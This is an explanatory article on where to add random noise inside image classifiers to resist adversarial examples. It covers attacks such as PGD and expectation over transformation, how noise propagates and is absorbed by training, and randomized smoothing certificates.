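# Where to inject noise in a neural network for robustness: the input, one layer or every layer

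## Adversarial examples, noise layers and the four places to put them

Noise injection is a method for making neural networks harder to fool by adding random numbers somewhere between the input and the prediction, with new numbers drawn each time the network runs. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a label such as "cat" or "truck" to a picture. An attacker can alter a picture, often by a barely visible amount, so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Researchers have added noise to the picture itself, to the output of one layer, before every convolution, and in every layer at a strength learned during training. The location matters because the layers before the noise process the altered picture without it, and the layers after it transform the noise along with the picture.

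### Layers, activations and gradients

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, does a short calculation and passes a new list on. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe a typical layer in essentially this form:

$$F_i(x) = \varphi(W_i x + b_i)$$

$W_i$ holds the layer's weights, $b_i$ is a list of constants, and training adjusts both. The layer then applies a nonlinear activation function $\varphi$ to each resulting number separately. ReLU, a very common choice, turns negative numbers into zero, and tanh maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. The layer's outputs are called its activations.

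A convolution is a layer that applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every pair of input and output numbers. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

A gradient measures how fast one quantity changes as others change. Training uses the gradient of the loss, a number that is large when the network's scores are wrong, with respect to the weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the same loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction to push each pixel to make the prediction worse.

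### Adversarial examples and their size

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the network gets it wrong. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, give the usual formal version. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and a budget $\varepsilon$, the altered image $\hat{x}$ is adversarial if

$$\arg\max_k f_k(\hat{x}) \neq y, \qquad \|\hat{x} - x\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{x} \in [0,1]^d$$

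where $f_k$ is the score for class $k$ and $d$ is the number of pixel values. In words: the label is wrong, the change stays within the budget, and the result is still a valid image. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. A targeted attack insists on a particular one.

The $p$ in the formula specifies the norm used to measure the change. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number, however many numbers change. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. An L-infinity budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, lets the attacker shift every one of them by 8 steps out of 255, which moves the image by about 1.74 in L2. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an L2 budget of 1.0 could allow a change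 of 255 steps to one pixel or 25 steps to each of a hundred pixels. A budget in one norm therefore can't be read as a budget in the other.

### What the attacker knows

Three attacks recur in this literature.

- Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the image back inside the budget, and repeats.
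- The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the nearest misclassified image, by minimising the distance from the original plus a weighted penalty for as long as the label is still right.
- Square Attack recolours randomly placed squares of the image and keeps a change only if it shrinks the lead of the correct class over its closest rival.

PGD and Carlini-Wagner are white-box attacks, which need the network's weights and gradients. Square Attack is query-based and needs only the scores the network returns for the images an attacker submits, so a defence that merely spoils the gradients does nothing against it.

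Whether an attack is adaptive is a separate matter that depends on what the attacker knows about the defence. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dziedzic and Krishnan, 2020) describes a non-adaptive white-box attacker, who knows all the weights but assumes there is no added defence, and a partially adaptive attacker, who knows that some perturbation protects the network but not which kind. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, instead includes adaptive attacks in its definition of white-box attacks. Because usage varies, the label "white-box" on an experiment does not show whether the attacker took the noise into account.

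In the threat model of *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), even a fully informed attacker knows only the distribution of the noise, not the particular values the network will draw when it makes its prediction.

### How expectation over transformation averages the noise away

Noise makes PGD harder because the network draws new noise on every run. The gradient from a single run is specific to that run's noise, so the attacker's steps partly follow random variation.

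Expectation over transformation (EOT) is the standard answer. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, devised it for a different purpose, to make images and printed objects that fool a classifier across changes of angle, lighting and camera noise. Against a network with noise inside, it works like this:

1. Run the current altered image through the network $n$ times, with fresh noise each time.
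2. Compute the gradient with respect to the pixels in each run.
3. Average the $n$ gradients.
4. Take one attack step along the average, pull the image back inside the budget, and start again with new noise.

The method works because the gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients, $\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x)]$. Averaging over $n$ runs preserves the part of the gradient that depends on the image, which is the same in every run, and shrinks the random part in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. A hundred runs therefore cut the random part tenfold but take a hundred times as much computation. A query-based attacker can do something similar by submitting the same image repeatedly and averaging the scores. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) documents a library with a wrapper that averages both predictions and gradients over a chosen number of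 random transformations.

EOT gives the attacker a good estimate of the gradient of the *averaged* network, but the noise stays in the defended network. Any protection that came only from hiding the gradient is lost. Some protection remains if training with noise has also moved the boundaries between classes further from the images, or if averaging has smoothed them. Any test of a noisy network has to separate these two effects, and an attack without EOT cannot do so.

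### The noise layer and its four placements

A noise layer adds freshly drawn random numbers to whatever passes through it. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, write this as $x \to x + \epsilon$, where each entry of $\epsilon$ usually comes from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, which is the strength of the noise. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, also show the noise's position in their notation. They write the network as $h(g(x))$, split at the point where the noise $Z$ is added, so the noisy network computes $h(g(x) + Z)$.

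The small network in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the options. It classifies 28-by-28 greyscale images of clothing, using three convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. Pooling steps between the convolutions shrink the image by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. For simplicity, each pooling step counts here as part of the convolutional layer before it. The input image is $x_0$, the outputs of the convolutional layers are $x_1$ to $x_3$, those of the next two layers are $x_4$ and $x_5$, and the final scores are $x_6$.

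| Placement | Where noise enters | Noise strengths to set |
|---|---|---|
| Input-only | $x_0$ | One |
| Single-layer | One of $x_1$ to $x_5$, for example $x_2$ | One |
| Per-convolution | $x_0$, $x_1$ and $x_2$, the inputs of the three convolutions | Usually two, by hand: one for $x_0$, one for the rest |
| Per-layer | All six layers, on their activations or their weights | Six, usually by training |

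Input-only noise leaves the network unchanged. The best-known example is Cohen and colleagues' randomized smoothing. Input-only noise is also the limiting case of single-layer noise, and Preble and colleagues treat it as noise at layer 0. They don't add noise to $x_6$, at the other end of the network, because that would simply add noise to the answer.

With single-layer noise at $x_2$, the first two convolutions run exactly as they would in an undefended network. The attacker's perturbation passes through both, and may grow, before any noise is added.

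Liu and colleagues proposed adding noise before every convolution, in a scheme called Random Self-Ensemble (RSE), which some later papers call RobustNet. They call the noise before the first convolution "init-noise" and the noise before all the others "inner-noise", and give the two different strengths. The noise before the second convolution is added at $x_1$, where single-layer noise after the first layer would also go, but in RSE the signal arriving there already carries noise from the input. RSE adds no noise before the fully connected layers at the end.

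Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, add noise to every layer and learn its strength along with the weights. When the noise is applied to the weights, layer $i$ computes with $W_i + \alpha_i \eta_i$ in place of $W_i$, where $\eta_i$ is a fresh table of random numbers and $\alpha_i$ is the learned strength. They combine this with adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network their correct labels. Noise on weights has a different effect from noise on activations. A convolution applies the same weights at every position, so one random change to a weight affects the whole image, whereas independent noise on activations varies from position to position.

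Noise added to a layer's output can go in before or after the activation function. *Internal noise in deep neural networks* (2026) treats these as separate cases. They differ because the activation function can shrink noise added before it. Suppose a tanh layer has computed the number 3, which tanh turns into 0.995. Adding noise of 0.5 before tanh gives tanh(3.5), or 0.998, so the output barely changes. Adding the same noise after tanh gives 1.495. The activation placements in the table all add the noise after the activation function.

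### Noise in training, at prediction, or both

A designer can switch the noise on during training, during prediction or during both, and these choices produce quite different defences.

A network trained with noise but run without it returns the same scores every time for a given image, so an attacker doesn't need EOT, and any gain in robustness has to come from the weights. Adding noise only at prediction avoids retraining, but the weights were not trained to handle the noise, which affects unaltered images as well as adversarial ones. RSE and PixelDP, by Lecuyer and colleagues, use noise at both stages. Preble and colleagues do too, but they first train the network without noise, then freeze every layer up to and including the noisy one and retrain only the later layers with the noise on.

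Method names are an unreliable guide to where and when noise is added. Liu and colleagues use "Gaussian data augmentation" to mean adding noise only to the training images, while Preble and colleagues apply a method of the same name in both training and evaluation.

A network that adds noise at prediction time can give the same picture different labels on different runs. Designers can make the label more stable by running the network several times, each with a new sample of the noise (a draw), and averaging the scores before picking a label. Cohen and colleagues instead pick the label that wins the most draws. The two methods can give different labels. If three draws give "cat" scores of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10 against "dog", cat wins the vote two to one, but dog has the higher average score, 0.60 to 0.40.

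Training normally uses one noise draw per example, even when prediction averages over many. Liu and colleagues justify this mismatch with Jensen's inequality. For the usual logarithmic loss, the average loss over single draws is never smaller than the loss of the averaged prediction. For example, if two draws give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their losses average 1.20, while the averaged probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. Training that lowers the average single-draw loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss of the averaged prediction.

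### What to compare, and what to hold fixed

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the same share after a named attack of a stated strength has altered the images. A better attack can lower it, and for a noisy network the attack's description includes the number of EOT draws. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no change up to a stated size can alter the label, even one found by a future attack. In the noise-based schemes, the proof relies on an estimate from a finite number of draws, so it has a small chance of being wrong, which more draws can reduce.

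A network's accuracy against the best possible attack lies between its certified accuracy and its robust accuracy. If a network scored 50% against PGD and had a certified accuracy of 30% for the same norm and budget, its accuracy against the best possible attack would be between 30% and 50%. The remaining measure is time per prediction, which grows with the number of noise draws.

Noise strength also affects these measures, which makes placements hard to compare. Cohen and colleagues describe the noise level $\sigma$ as controlling the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. An experiment that compares weak noise on the input with strong noise at layer 2 therefore can't separate the effect of position from the effect of strength.

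One remedy is to tune each placement until clean accuracy is the same everywhere and only then compare robustness. This suits a practical question, such as what three lost points of accuracy can buy. The other is to hold the noise strength fixed. Preble and colleagues do this by rescaling the noise so that its variance per activation is the same in every condition they compare:

$$\frac{1}{n_L}\,\mathrm{Tr}(C)$$

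where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the noise (its diagonal lists the variance at each activation) and $n_L$ is the number of activations in the layer. That isolates position well enough when the layers work on similar scales, and in their network tanh keeps every hidden activation between −1 and 1. ReLU sets no such ceiling. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would swamp activations of around 0.05 and be negligible next to activations of around 10, and training can take a layer from one situation to the other just by enlarging its weights. Dziedzic and Krishnan accordingly use the standard deviation of the numbers entering each convolution as their guide to how much noise to add there.

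## How noise at one layer reaches the output

Later layers may amplify or shrink the noise before it reaches the output. When the noise is small, the gradient of the output with respect to the noisy layer's activations is enough to estimate how much the output will change.

### The variance formula

Write the network as $f(x) = g(h(x))$, where $h$ is the part before the noise and $g$ the part after it. (Lecuyer and colleagues use the same two letters the other way round.) The noise layer adds a vector $\delta$ with independent entries, each with mean zero and variance $v$. If $\ell$ is the loss, then to first order

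$$\ell(g(h(x)+\delta)) \approx \ell(f(x)) + \nabla_h \ell \cdot \delta$$

where $\nabla_h \ell$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the noisy layer. The last term is a weighted sum of independent random numbers, so its variance is $v$ times the sum of the squared weights:

$$\mathrm{Var} \approx v\,\|\nabla_h \ell\|^2$$

The same noise therefore does more at a layer where the loss is steep than at a layer where it is flat.

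Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, use this formula to explain how noise hinders an attacker who sees only the scores. The attacker tries a random step with variance $\mu$ per pixel and keeps it if the correct class's lead shrinks. The step itself changes the lead with variance $\mu\|\nabla_x \ell\|^2$. Comparing "before" with "after" takes two queries, each with its own noise, and together these contribute $2v\|\nabla_h \ell\|^2$. The chance of misjudging the step rises with the ratio of the two:

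$$\frac{2v}{\mu}\cdot\frac{\|\nabla_h \ell\|^2}{\|\nabla_x \ell\|^2}$$

At a ratio of 1, the attacker misjudges a quarter of the steps. At very high ratios, that share approaches half, and adding more noise barely helps.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the prediction on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They added noise of fixed strength to one layer at a time in a convolutional network (VGG19) and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They attacked both networks using Square Attack, with a limit of 1,000 queries per image.

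| Network | Noisy layer | Mean gradient norm | Accuracy under Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 1 | 1.324 | 56.7% |
| VGG19 | 4 | 0.842 | 52.5% |
| VGG19 | 12 | 2.514 | 63.0% |
| VGG19 | 15 | 1.710 | 50.6% |
| ViT | 1 | 0.615 | 77.3% |
| ViT | 4 | 0.462 | 75.3% |
| ViT | 8 | 0.324 | 65.8% |
| ViT | 11 | 0.214 | 48.3% |

In the transformer, accuracy and gradient norm fall together. VGG19 fits this pattern less well, because layer 15 has the second-highest gradient norm of the four layers but the lowest accuracy. Under SignHunt, a different query-based attack, layer 15 had the highest accuracy of the four, at 37.4%. The formula is therefore a decent guide to where noise will have an effect, but it doesn't rank layers reliably, and the depth of the layer with the highest gradient norm varies between architectures.

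### What input noise looks like when it arrives

Let $J$ be the Jacobian of $h$, the table of derivatives of every activation at the layer with respect to every pixel. Small input noise $\xi$ arrives at the layer as $J\xi$, with covariance

$$v\,J J^{\top}$$

In a single layer, multiplying by the weights $W$ turns input noise with covariance $\Sigma$ into noise with covariance $W\Sigma W^{\top}$, as Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2014) describe in *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks*.

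The earlier layers therefore determine the shape of the noise. Suppose two activations each add up the same two pixels. Then every entry of $J$ is 1 and every entry of $JJ^{\top}$ is 2, so both activations receive noise of variance $2v$, and the noise is always identical in both. Input noise therefore can't change the difference between them, whereas independent noise added at the layer itself can.

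In a real network the difference is large. A first convolution with 64 channels turns the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image into 65,536 activations. Input noise and an attacker's perturbation both pass through this convolution, so each can move the activations in at most 3,072 independent directions. Independent noise added at the layer spreads over all 65,536 directions, so at least 95% of its variance is in directions that no change to the image could produce. The later layers can learn to filter out much of that variance.

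A designer can also choose the covariance directly. For noise with covariance $\Sigma$, the variance formula becomes $\nabla_h \ell^{\top}\,\Sigma\,\nabla_h \ell$. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2020), in *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, add noise just before the final layer and learn $\Sigma$ along with the weights. Only a linear step with weights $w$ remains after that point, so the variance of the score is exactly $w^{\top}\Sigma w$, with no approximation. For two classes they prove that an attack can raise the probability of error by at most

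$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2\pi\, w^{\top}\Sigma w}}$$

where $\Delta$ is a bound on how far the attack can move the noise-free score. The reason is geometric. A bell curve with standard deviation $s$ is never taller than $1/(s\sqrt{2\pi})$, so sliding it by $\Delta$ carries at most $\Delta/(s\sqrt{2\pi})$ of its area across the decision boundary. With $\Delta = 0.1$ and $s = 0.2$ the limit is 20 percentage points. The bound covers only the gap between clean and attacked error, though, and very strong noise can close that gap by making the network wrong on clean images as well.

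### Random noise and attacks travel differently

A layer can amplify an adversarial perturbation more than random noise of the same length, because an attacker can choose the direction the layer stretches most, while noise is spread across all directions. For example, if a layer with 100 inputs stretches one direction tenfold and leaves the other 99 unchanged, a perturbation of length 1 along the stretched direction comes out with length 10. Random noise of length 1 typically comes out with a length of about 1.4, because only a small part of it lies in that direction.

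Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, show that trained networks transmit signal better than random noise. They added Gaussian noise to the input of one layer of a VGG-19 network, scaled to 10% of the size of that input, and measured how much remained at later layers. The noise shrank rapidly relative to the signal. An attack aligned with the signal need not shrink, so noise added early can become weaker relative to the attack as both move through the network.

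How much noise reaches the output also depends on the network's architecture. Arora and colleagues define a quantity called the cushion, which is high when a stretch of the network transmits its actual input much better than random noise. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) measured the cushion in residual networks, where identity connections add each block's input to its output. In the fifth of nine blocks of a 20-layer network, the average cushion was 0.20, compared with 0.00000027 in the matching block of a network without those connections.

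### Noise in several layers

With independent noise in several layers, each source makes its own contribution to the first-order change in the loss. The cross terms average to zero, so the variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var} \approx \sum_k v_k\,\|\nabla_{h_k} \ell\|^2$$

A network with one number per layer makes this concrete. Let three layers multiply their input by 2, 2 and 0.5, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 0.1 wherever it enters. Noise at the input passes through all three gains, whose product is 2, and reaches the output with a standard deviation of 0.2. Noise after layer 1 meets gains of 2 and 0.5 and arrives at 0.1. Noise after layer 2 arrives at 0.05. All three together give

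$$\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.23$$

Noise injected in all three places is only about 15% stronger at the output than noise injected at the input alone, because the contributions add as squares and the largest one dominates the sum. Which injection point contributes most depends entirely on the layers' gains. With gains of 0.5, 0.5 and 2, noise injected at the input would reach the output at 0.05, and noise injected after layer 2 would reach it at 0.2.

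### Absorption

Multiplying the first gain by 10 and dividing the second by 10 doesn't change the function the network computes, since the product of the gains is still 2. But noise added between the two gains loses most of its effect on the output.

| Where the noise enters | Output deviation, gains 2, 2, 0.5 | Output deviation, gains 20, 0.2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| After layer 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
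| After layer 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| All three | 0.23 | 0.21 |

The signal after layer 1 is now ten times larger, but the noise is the same size. An attacker's shift of 0.1 at the input used to reach that point as 0.2, and now reaches it as 2. This effect, called absorption, leaves the network as easy to attack as if the noise had been ten times weaker from the start. Input noise can't be absorbed this way because no trainable layer comes before it.

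The same rescaling works in real networks with ReLU, because ReLU(10z) equals 10 times ReLU(z). Multiplying a layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. With tanh, rescaling works only to a limited extent, because the activations can't grow beyond 1.

*Walking Noise* (2022) injected noise into one layer at a time and found that training with additive noise made the weights larger, which raised the signal relative to the noise. Larger weights don't help against multiplicative noise, because it grows with the signal. Training with multiplicative noise could instead push the weights towards two values, which made the network extremely robust to the noise.

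A network can also learn to shrink the noise if the noise strength is trainable. In *Noise Injection Node Regularization for Robust Learning*, Levi, Bloch and colleagues (2022) fed one random number per example into a layer through trainable weights. At moderate noise levels, those weights decayed exponentially in the early part of training. Learned noise strengths in per-layer schemes can drift to zero too, so Rakin and colleagues exempt theirs from weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

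Weight decay is more useful for keeping the network from absorbing the noise with large weights. In the scalar example, the squared gains add up to 8.25 before the rescaling and about 400 after it, so a penalty on squared weights strongly discourages the rescaling. Schemes that prove robustness use a stricter remedy and cap the sensitivity of the layers before the noise.

Absorption doesn't necessarily cancel the effects the noise had earlier in training. When Levi and colleagues switched the noise off for testing, their networks still withstood random corruption of the input better than networks trained without noise, so the noise must have changed the other weights.

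### Noise as a training penalty

A second-order expansion shows what changes in them. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the activations at the noisy layer. Averaging over the noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(h+\delta)] \approx \ell(h) + \mathbb{E}[\nabla_h\ell\cdot\delta] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[\delta^{\top} H \delta] = \ell(h) + \frac{v}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

The first-order term vanishes because the noise has mean zero. In the second-order term, the products of different noise entries average to zero and each squared entry averages to $v$, so only the diagonal of $H$ contributes. Training with small noise is therefore roughly the same as training without noise and adding $\frac{v}{2}\operatorname{tr}(H)$ to the loss.

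To see how this penalises sensitivity, take the squared loss $\tfrac12(y-t)^2$ for a single output $y$ with target $t$. Its second derivative with respect to one activation is

$$\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial h}\right)^2 + (y-t)\,\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial h^2}$$

The first part is the squared sensitivity of the output, and the second can have either sign. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that for input noise the second part drops out at the minimum, leaving only the squared sensitivity. This happens because a flexible enough network with plenty of data predicts the average target for each input, apart from a correction about as small as the noise variance, so $y-t$ averages to almost nothing.

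In the scalar example with this loss, the penalty is half the output variance, so it is 0.02 for noise at the input, 0.005 after layer 1 and 0.00125 after layer 2. The penalty for noise after layer 1 depends only on the gains of layers 2 and 3, so training can reduce it by moving gain into layer 1, which is absorption again. The penalty for input noise depends on the product of all three gains, so training can reduce it only by making the whole network less sensitive to its input.

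Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, worked out the case with noise at the input and in every layer except the last. For squared loss the penalty is

$$R = \frac12 \sum_{k} v_k\,\|A_k\|_F^2$$

where $A_k$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the activations at layer $k$, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. A layer's own gain appears in the term for every noise source before it. In a six-layer network the last layer's gain appears in six terms and the first layer's in only one, the term for input noise. In six-layer ReLU networks trained this way, Camuto and colleagues found that the weights shrank steadily towards the output, a pattern absent from networks trained without noise. For defence this is a slightly awkward result: noise everywhere restrains the late layers most, while the first layer,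 where the attack comes in, answers only to the noise at the input.

With cross-entropy, the usual logarithmic loss for classifiers, the penalty also weights each class's sensitivity by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives that class. The weight is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so images that the network classifies confidently contribute little to the penalty.

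The penalty accounts for most of the average effect of the noise, at least early in training. Camuto and colleagues compared the penalty with the remaining higher-order terms in 250 freshly initialised networks, at noise variances from 0.1 to 4, and the penalty was larger every time. It stayed larger through the first 100 training steps, where the comparison ended. Networks trained with the penalty instead of the noise also had nearly the same test loss curves as networks trained with the noise.

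Each training step uses a single draw of the noise, which affects training in a way that the average over draws leaves out. In *Asymmetric Heavy Tails and Implicit Bias in Gaussian Noise Injections*, Camuto, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that these draws give the weight updates a skewed distribution with occasional very large values, even though the injected noise is Gaussian. This made the networks perform worse than networks trained with the averaged penalty alone.

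### From curvature to a Lipschitz constant

Liu and colleagues go further in explaining RSE and present noisy training as a penalty on the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio between a change in the loss and the change in the input that caused it. A small Lipschitz constant would guarantee that no small perturbation of any input could change the loss much. They assume that the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so that the trace of $H$ is at least as large as its largest entry. They then replace the trace with the Lipschitz constant.

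The assumption fits deep networks poorly because their loss usually curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Curvatures of 5 and −5, for example, add up to a trace of zero even though the surface curves in both directions.

Even if the loss were convex, a small trace would not guarantee a small Lipschitz constant, because the trace measures how quickly the slope changes and the Lipschitz constant measures the slope itself. The function $\ell(x) = 1000x$ is convex and its second derivative is zero everywhere, but its Lipschitz constant is 1,000. ReLU networks are close to this example. Their scores are piecewise linear, so away from the boundaries between pieces all the curvature comes from the loss, and with cross-entropy that curvature is tiny wherever the network is confident. Such a network can be very steep around a training image even when the penalty is almost zero.

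Small noise discourages sensitivity on average near the training images, to the extent that the network fits them. For squared loss, it also limits sensitivity in the worst direction at those points, since the sum of squared sensitivities can't be smaller than the largest of them. The noise doesn't limit sensitivity at other inputs. Evidence for RSE's robustness has to come separately, from the attacks that people have tried against it.

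### Where the approximations fail

The expansions assume small noise. If everything after the noise is linear and the loss is squared error, the second-order formula is exact at any noise strength, because there are no higher-order terms. In other networks, as Levi and colleagues point out, the higher-order terms can become as important as the first two, and the series may not converge.

The linear formula can be inaccurate for ReLU even at modest noise strengths when activations are near zero. For an input of 0.05 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, the formula predicts an output with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.1. But ReLU sets the 31% of draws that fall below zero to zero, so the output has a mean of 0.070 and a standard deviation of 0.074. For an input of −0.05, the gradient is zero and the formula predicts no effect, but 31% of draws are positive and pass through. The shift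 in the mean matters for the analysis by Nguyen and colleagues, which assumes that the noisy network's average output equals its noise-free output.

How much this adds up to across a whole network has to be measured. Arora and colleagues argue that small noise switches only a few units on or off, and the departures from linear behaviour they measured on VGG-19 were small. Levi and colleagues also found that the joins between ReLU's linear pieces did not change their qualitative conclusions. The theorem by Camuto and colleagues formally excludes ReLU because it requires a loss with derivatives of every order.

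Normalisation layers also make the formulas inaccurate, because noise changes the number these layers divide by. Batch normalisation, the common kind in image classifiers, subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both computed over a batch of images during training. If noise added just before this step has the same standard deviation as the signal, the divisor grows by a factor of 1.41 and the signal shrinks to 71% of its usual size. A calculation that uses the divisor from a noise-free run therefore overestimates the signal.

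How easily training can reduce the noise relative to the signal also depends on whether the noise is added before or after normalisation. If it is added between a convolution and its normalisation step, training only has to enlarge the convolution's weights. The normalisation then scales everything back down, so the next layer doesn't have to adjust. If the noise is added after the normalisation step, enlarging those weights doesn't help, because the normalisation cancels the increase. But most normalisation layers then multiply the result by a learned scale factor, which training can enlarge instead.

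## Noise on the input only, and how attackers get around it

Input-only noise is the easiest kind to add. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) adds it with one line of code, `x = x + sigma * torch.randn_like(x)`, which works with any network because it changes only the input image. Input noise can also provide provable robustness through a method called randomized smoothing, whose L2 guarantee is the largest possible without knowing more about the network. But useful guarantees require strong noise, a network that can still classify noisy images, and many random draws of the noise. Weak noise added to an already trained network has no such guarantee, and an attacker who expects it can usually get around it.

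### The randomized smoothing certificate

Cohen and colleagues start with any classifier $f$ and build a smoothed classifier $g$, which returns the class that $f$ picks most often under Gaussian noise:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\, \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\epsilon) = c\big), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ returns the most common class for a noisy copy of $x$, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. No perturbation with an L2 norm below $R$ can change the label that $g$ gives, where

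$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is $0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64$. If $p_A$ rises to 0.99 and $p_B$ falls to 0.01, the radius grows to 1.16.

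The proof constructs the worst classifier that fits these probabilities. With two classes, that classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the image, which is 0.64 when $\sigma = 0.5$. Moving the image that far brings the vote to a tie. Every other classifier with the same $p_A$ can withstand at least as large a move. The result is also tight, because for any perturbation longer than $R$, some classifier with the same class probabilities changes its label.

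The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, so it covers networks of any size or design. It requires the exact class probabilities or safe bounds on them, and nobody can compute the exact values for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate a lower bound on $p_A$ from 100,000 noise draws per image, with a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that is too large. For everyday predictions they use far fewer draws and let the classifier abstain when the vote is close. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation slightly smaller than $R$, which can bring the vote close to a tie and make the classifier abstain most of the time, although the classifier will still rarely give a wrong label.

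Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each radius, they report the noise level that gave the highest certified accuracy:

| L2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ moves it by about 194 in L2, while the certified radius is only 1 or 2. A network trained only on clean pictures often mislabels pictures this noisy. The theorem still holds for such a network, but a certificate for the wrong label is useless, so Cohen and colleagues train the network on noisy pictures.

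### Certified results in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers found a way to keep a classifier trained on clean pictures. They put a denoiser in front of it, and the combination counts as the $f$ in the theorem, so the certificate still applies. The usual denoiser is a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show where this goes wrong. If $\epsilon$ is the standardised noise that went in and $\tilde\epsilon$ is the denoiser's estimate of it, the classifier receives

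$$x + \sigma(\epsilon - \tilde\epsilon)$$

Any error in the estimate is therefore multiplied by $\sigma$ before it reaches the classifier, and the denoised pictures differ from those it was trained on. Hedayatnia and colleagues search for the noise that makes the denoised picture most confusing to the classifier, then train the classifier on these pictures. They report the highest certified L2 accuracy at the time on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

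Using more computation for denoising doesn't always help. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) combined a diffusion model with a classifier that scored 88.6% on ordinary ImageNet pictures. It found that extra random denoising steps added variance and reduced clean accuracy.

Using a single noise level $\sigma$ for every image is another limit, because certifying many images at small radii requires a small $\sigma$ and certifying any at large radii requires a large one. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) prove in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that the certificate still holds if $\sigma$ varies between images, as long as it is constant around each one. Their method uses one smoothed network to choose $\sigma$ and another to classify. Both outputs must be stable, so if the choice of $\sigma$ is stable up to a radius of 0.8 and the label up to 1.1, the certified radius is 0.8. On CIFAR-10, the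 method improved certified accuracy over earlier methods that vary the noise by image by a relative 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. On ImageNet, the relative gains were 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Prediction takes about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

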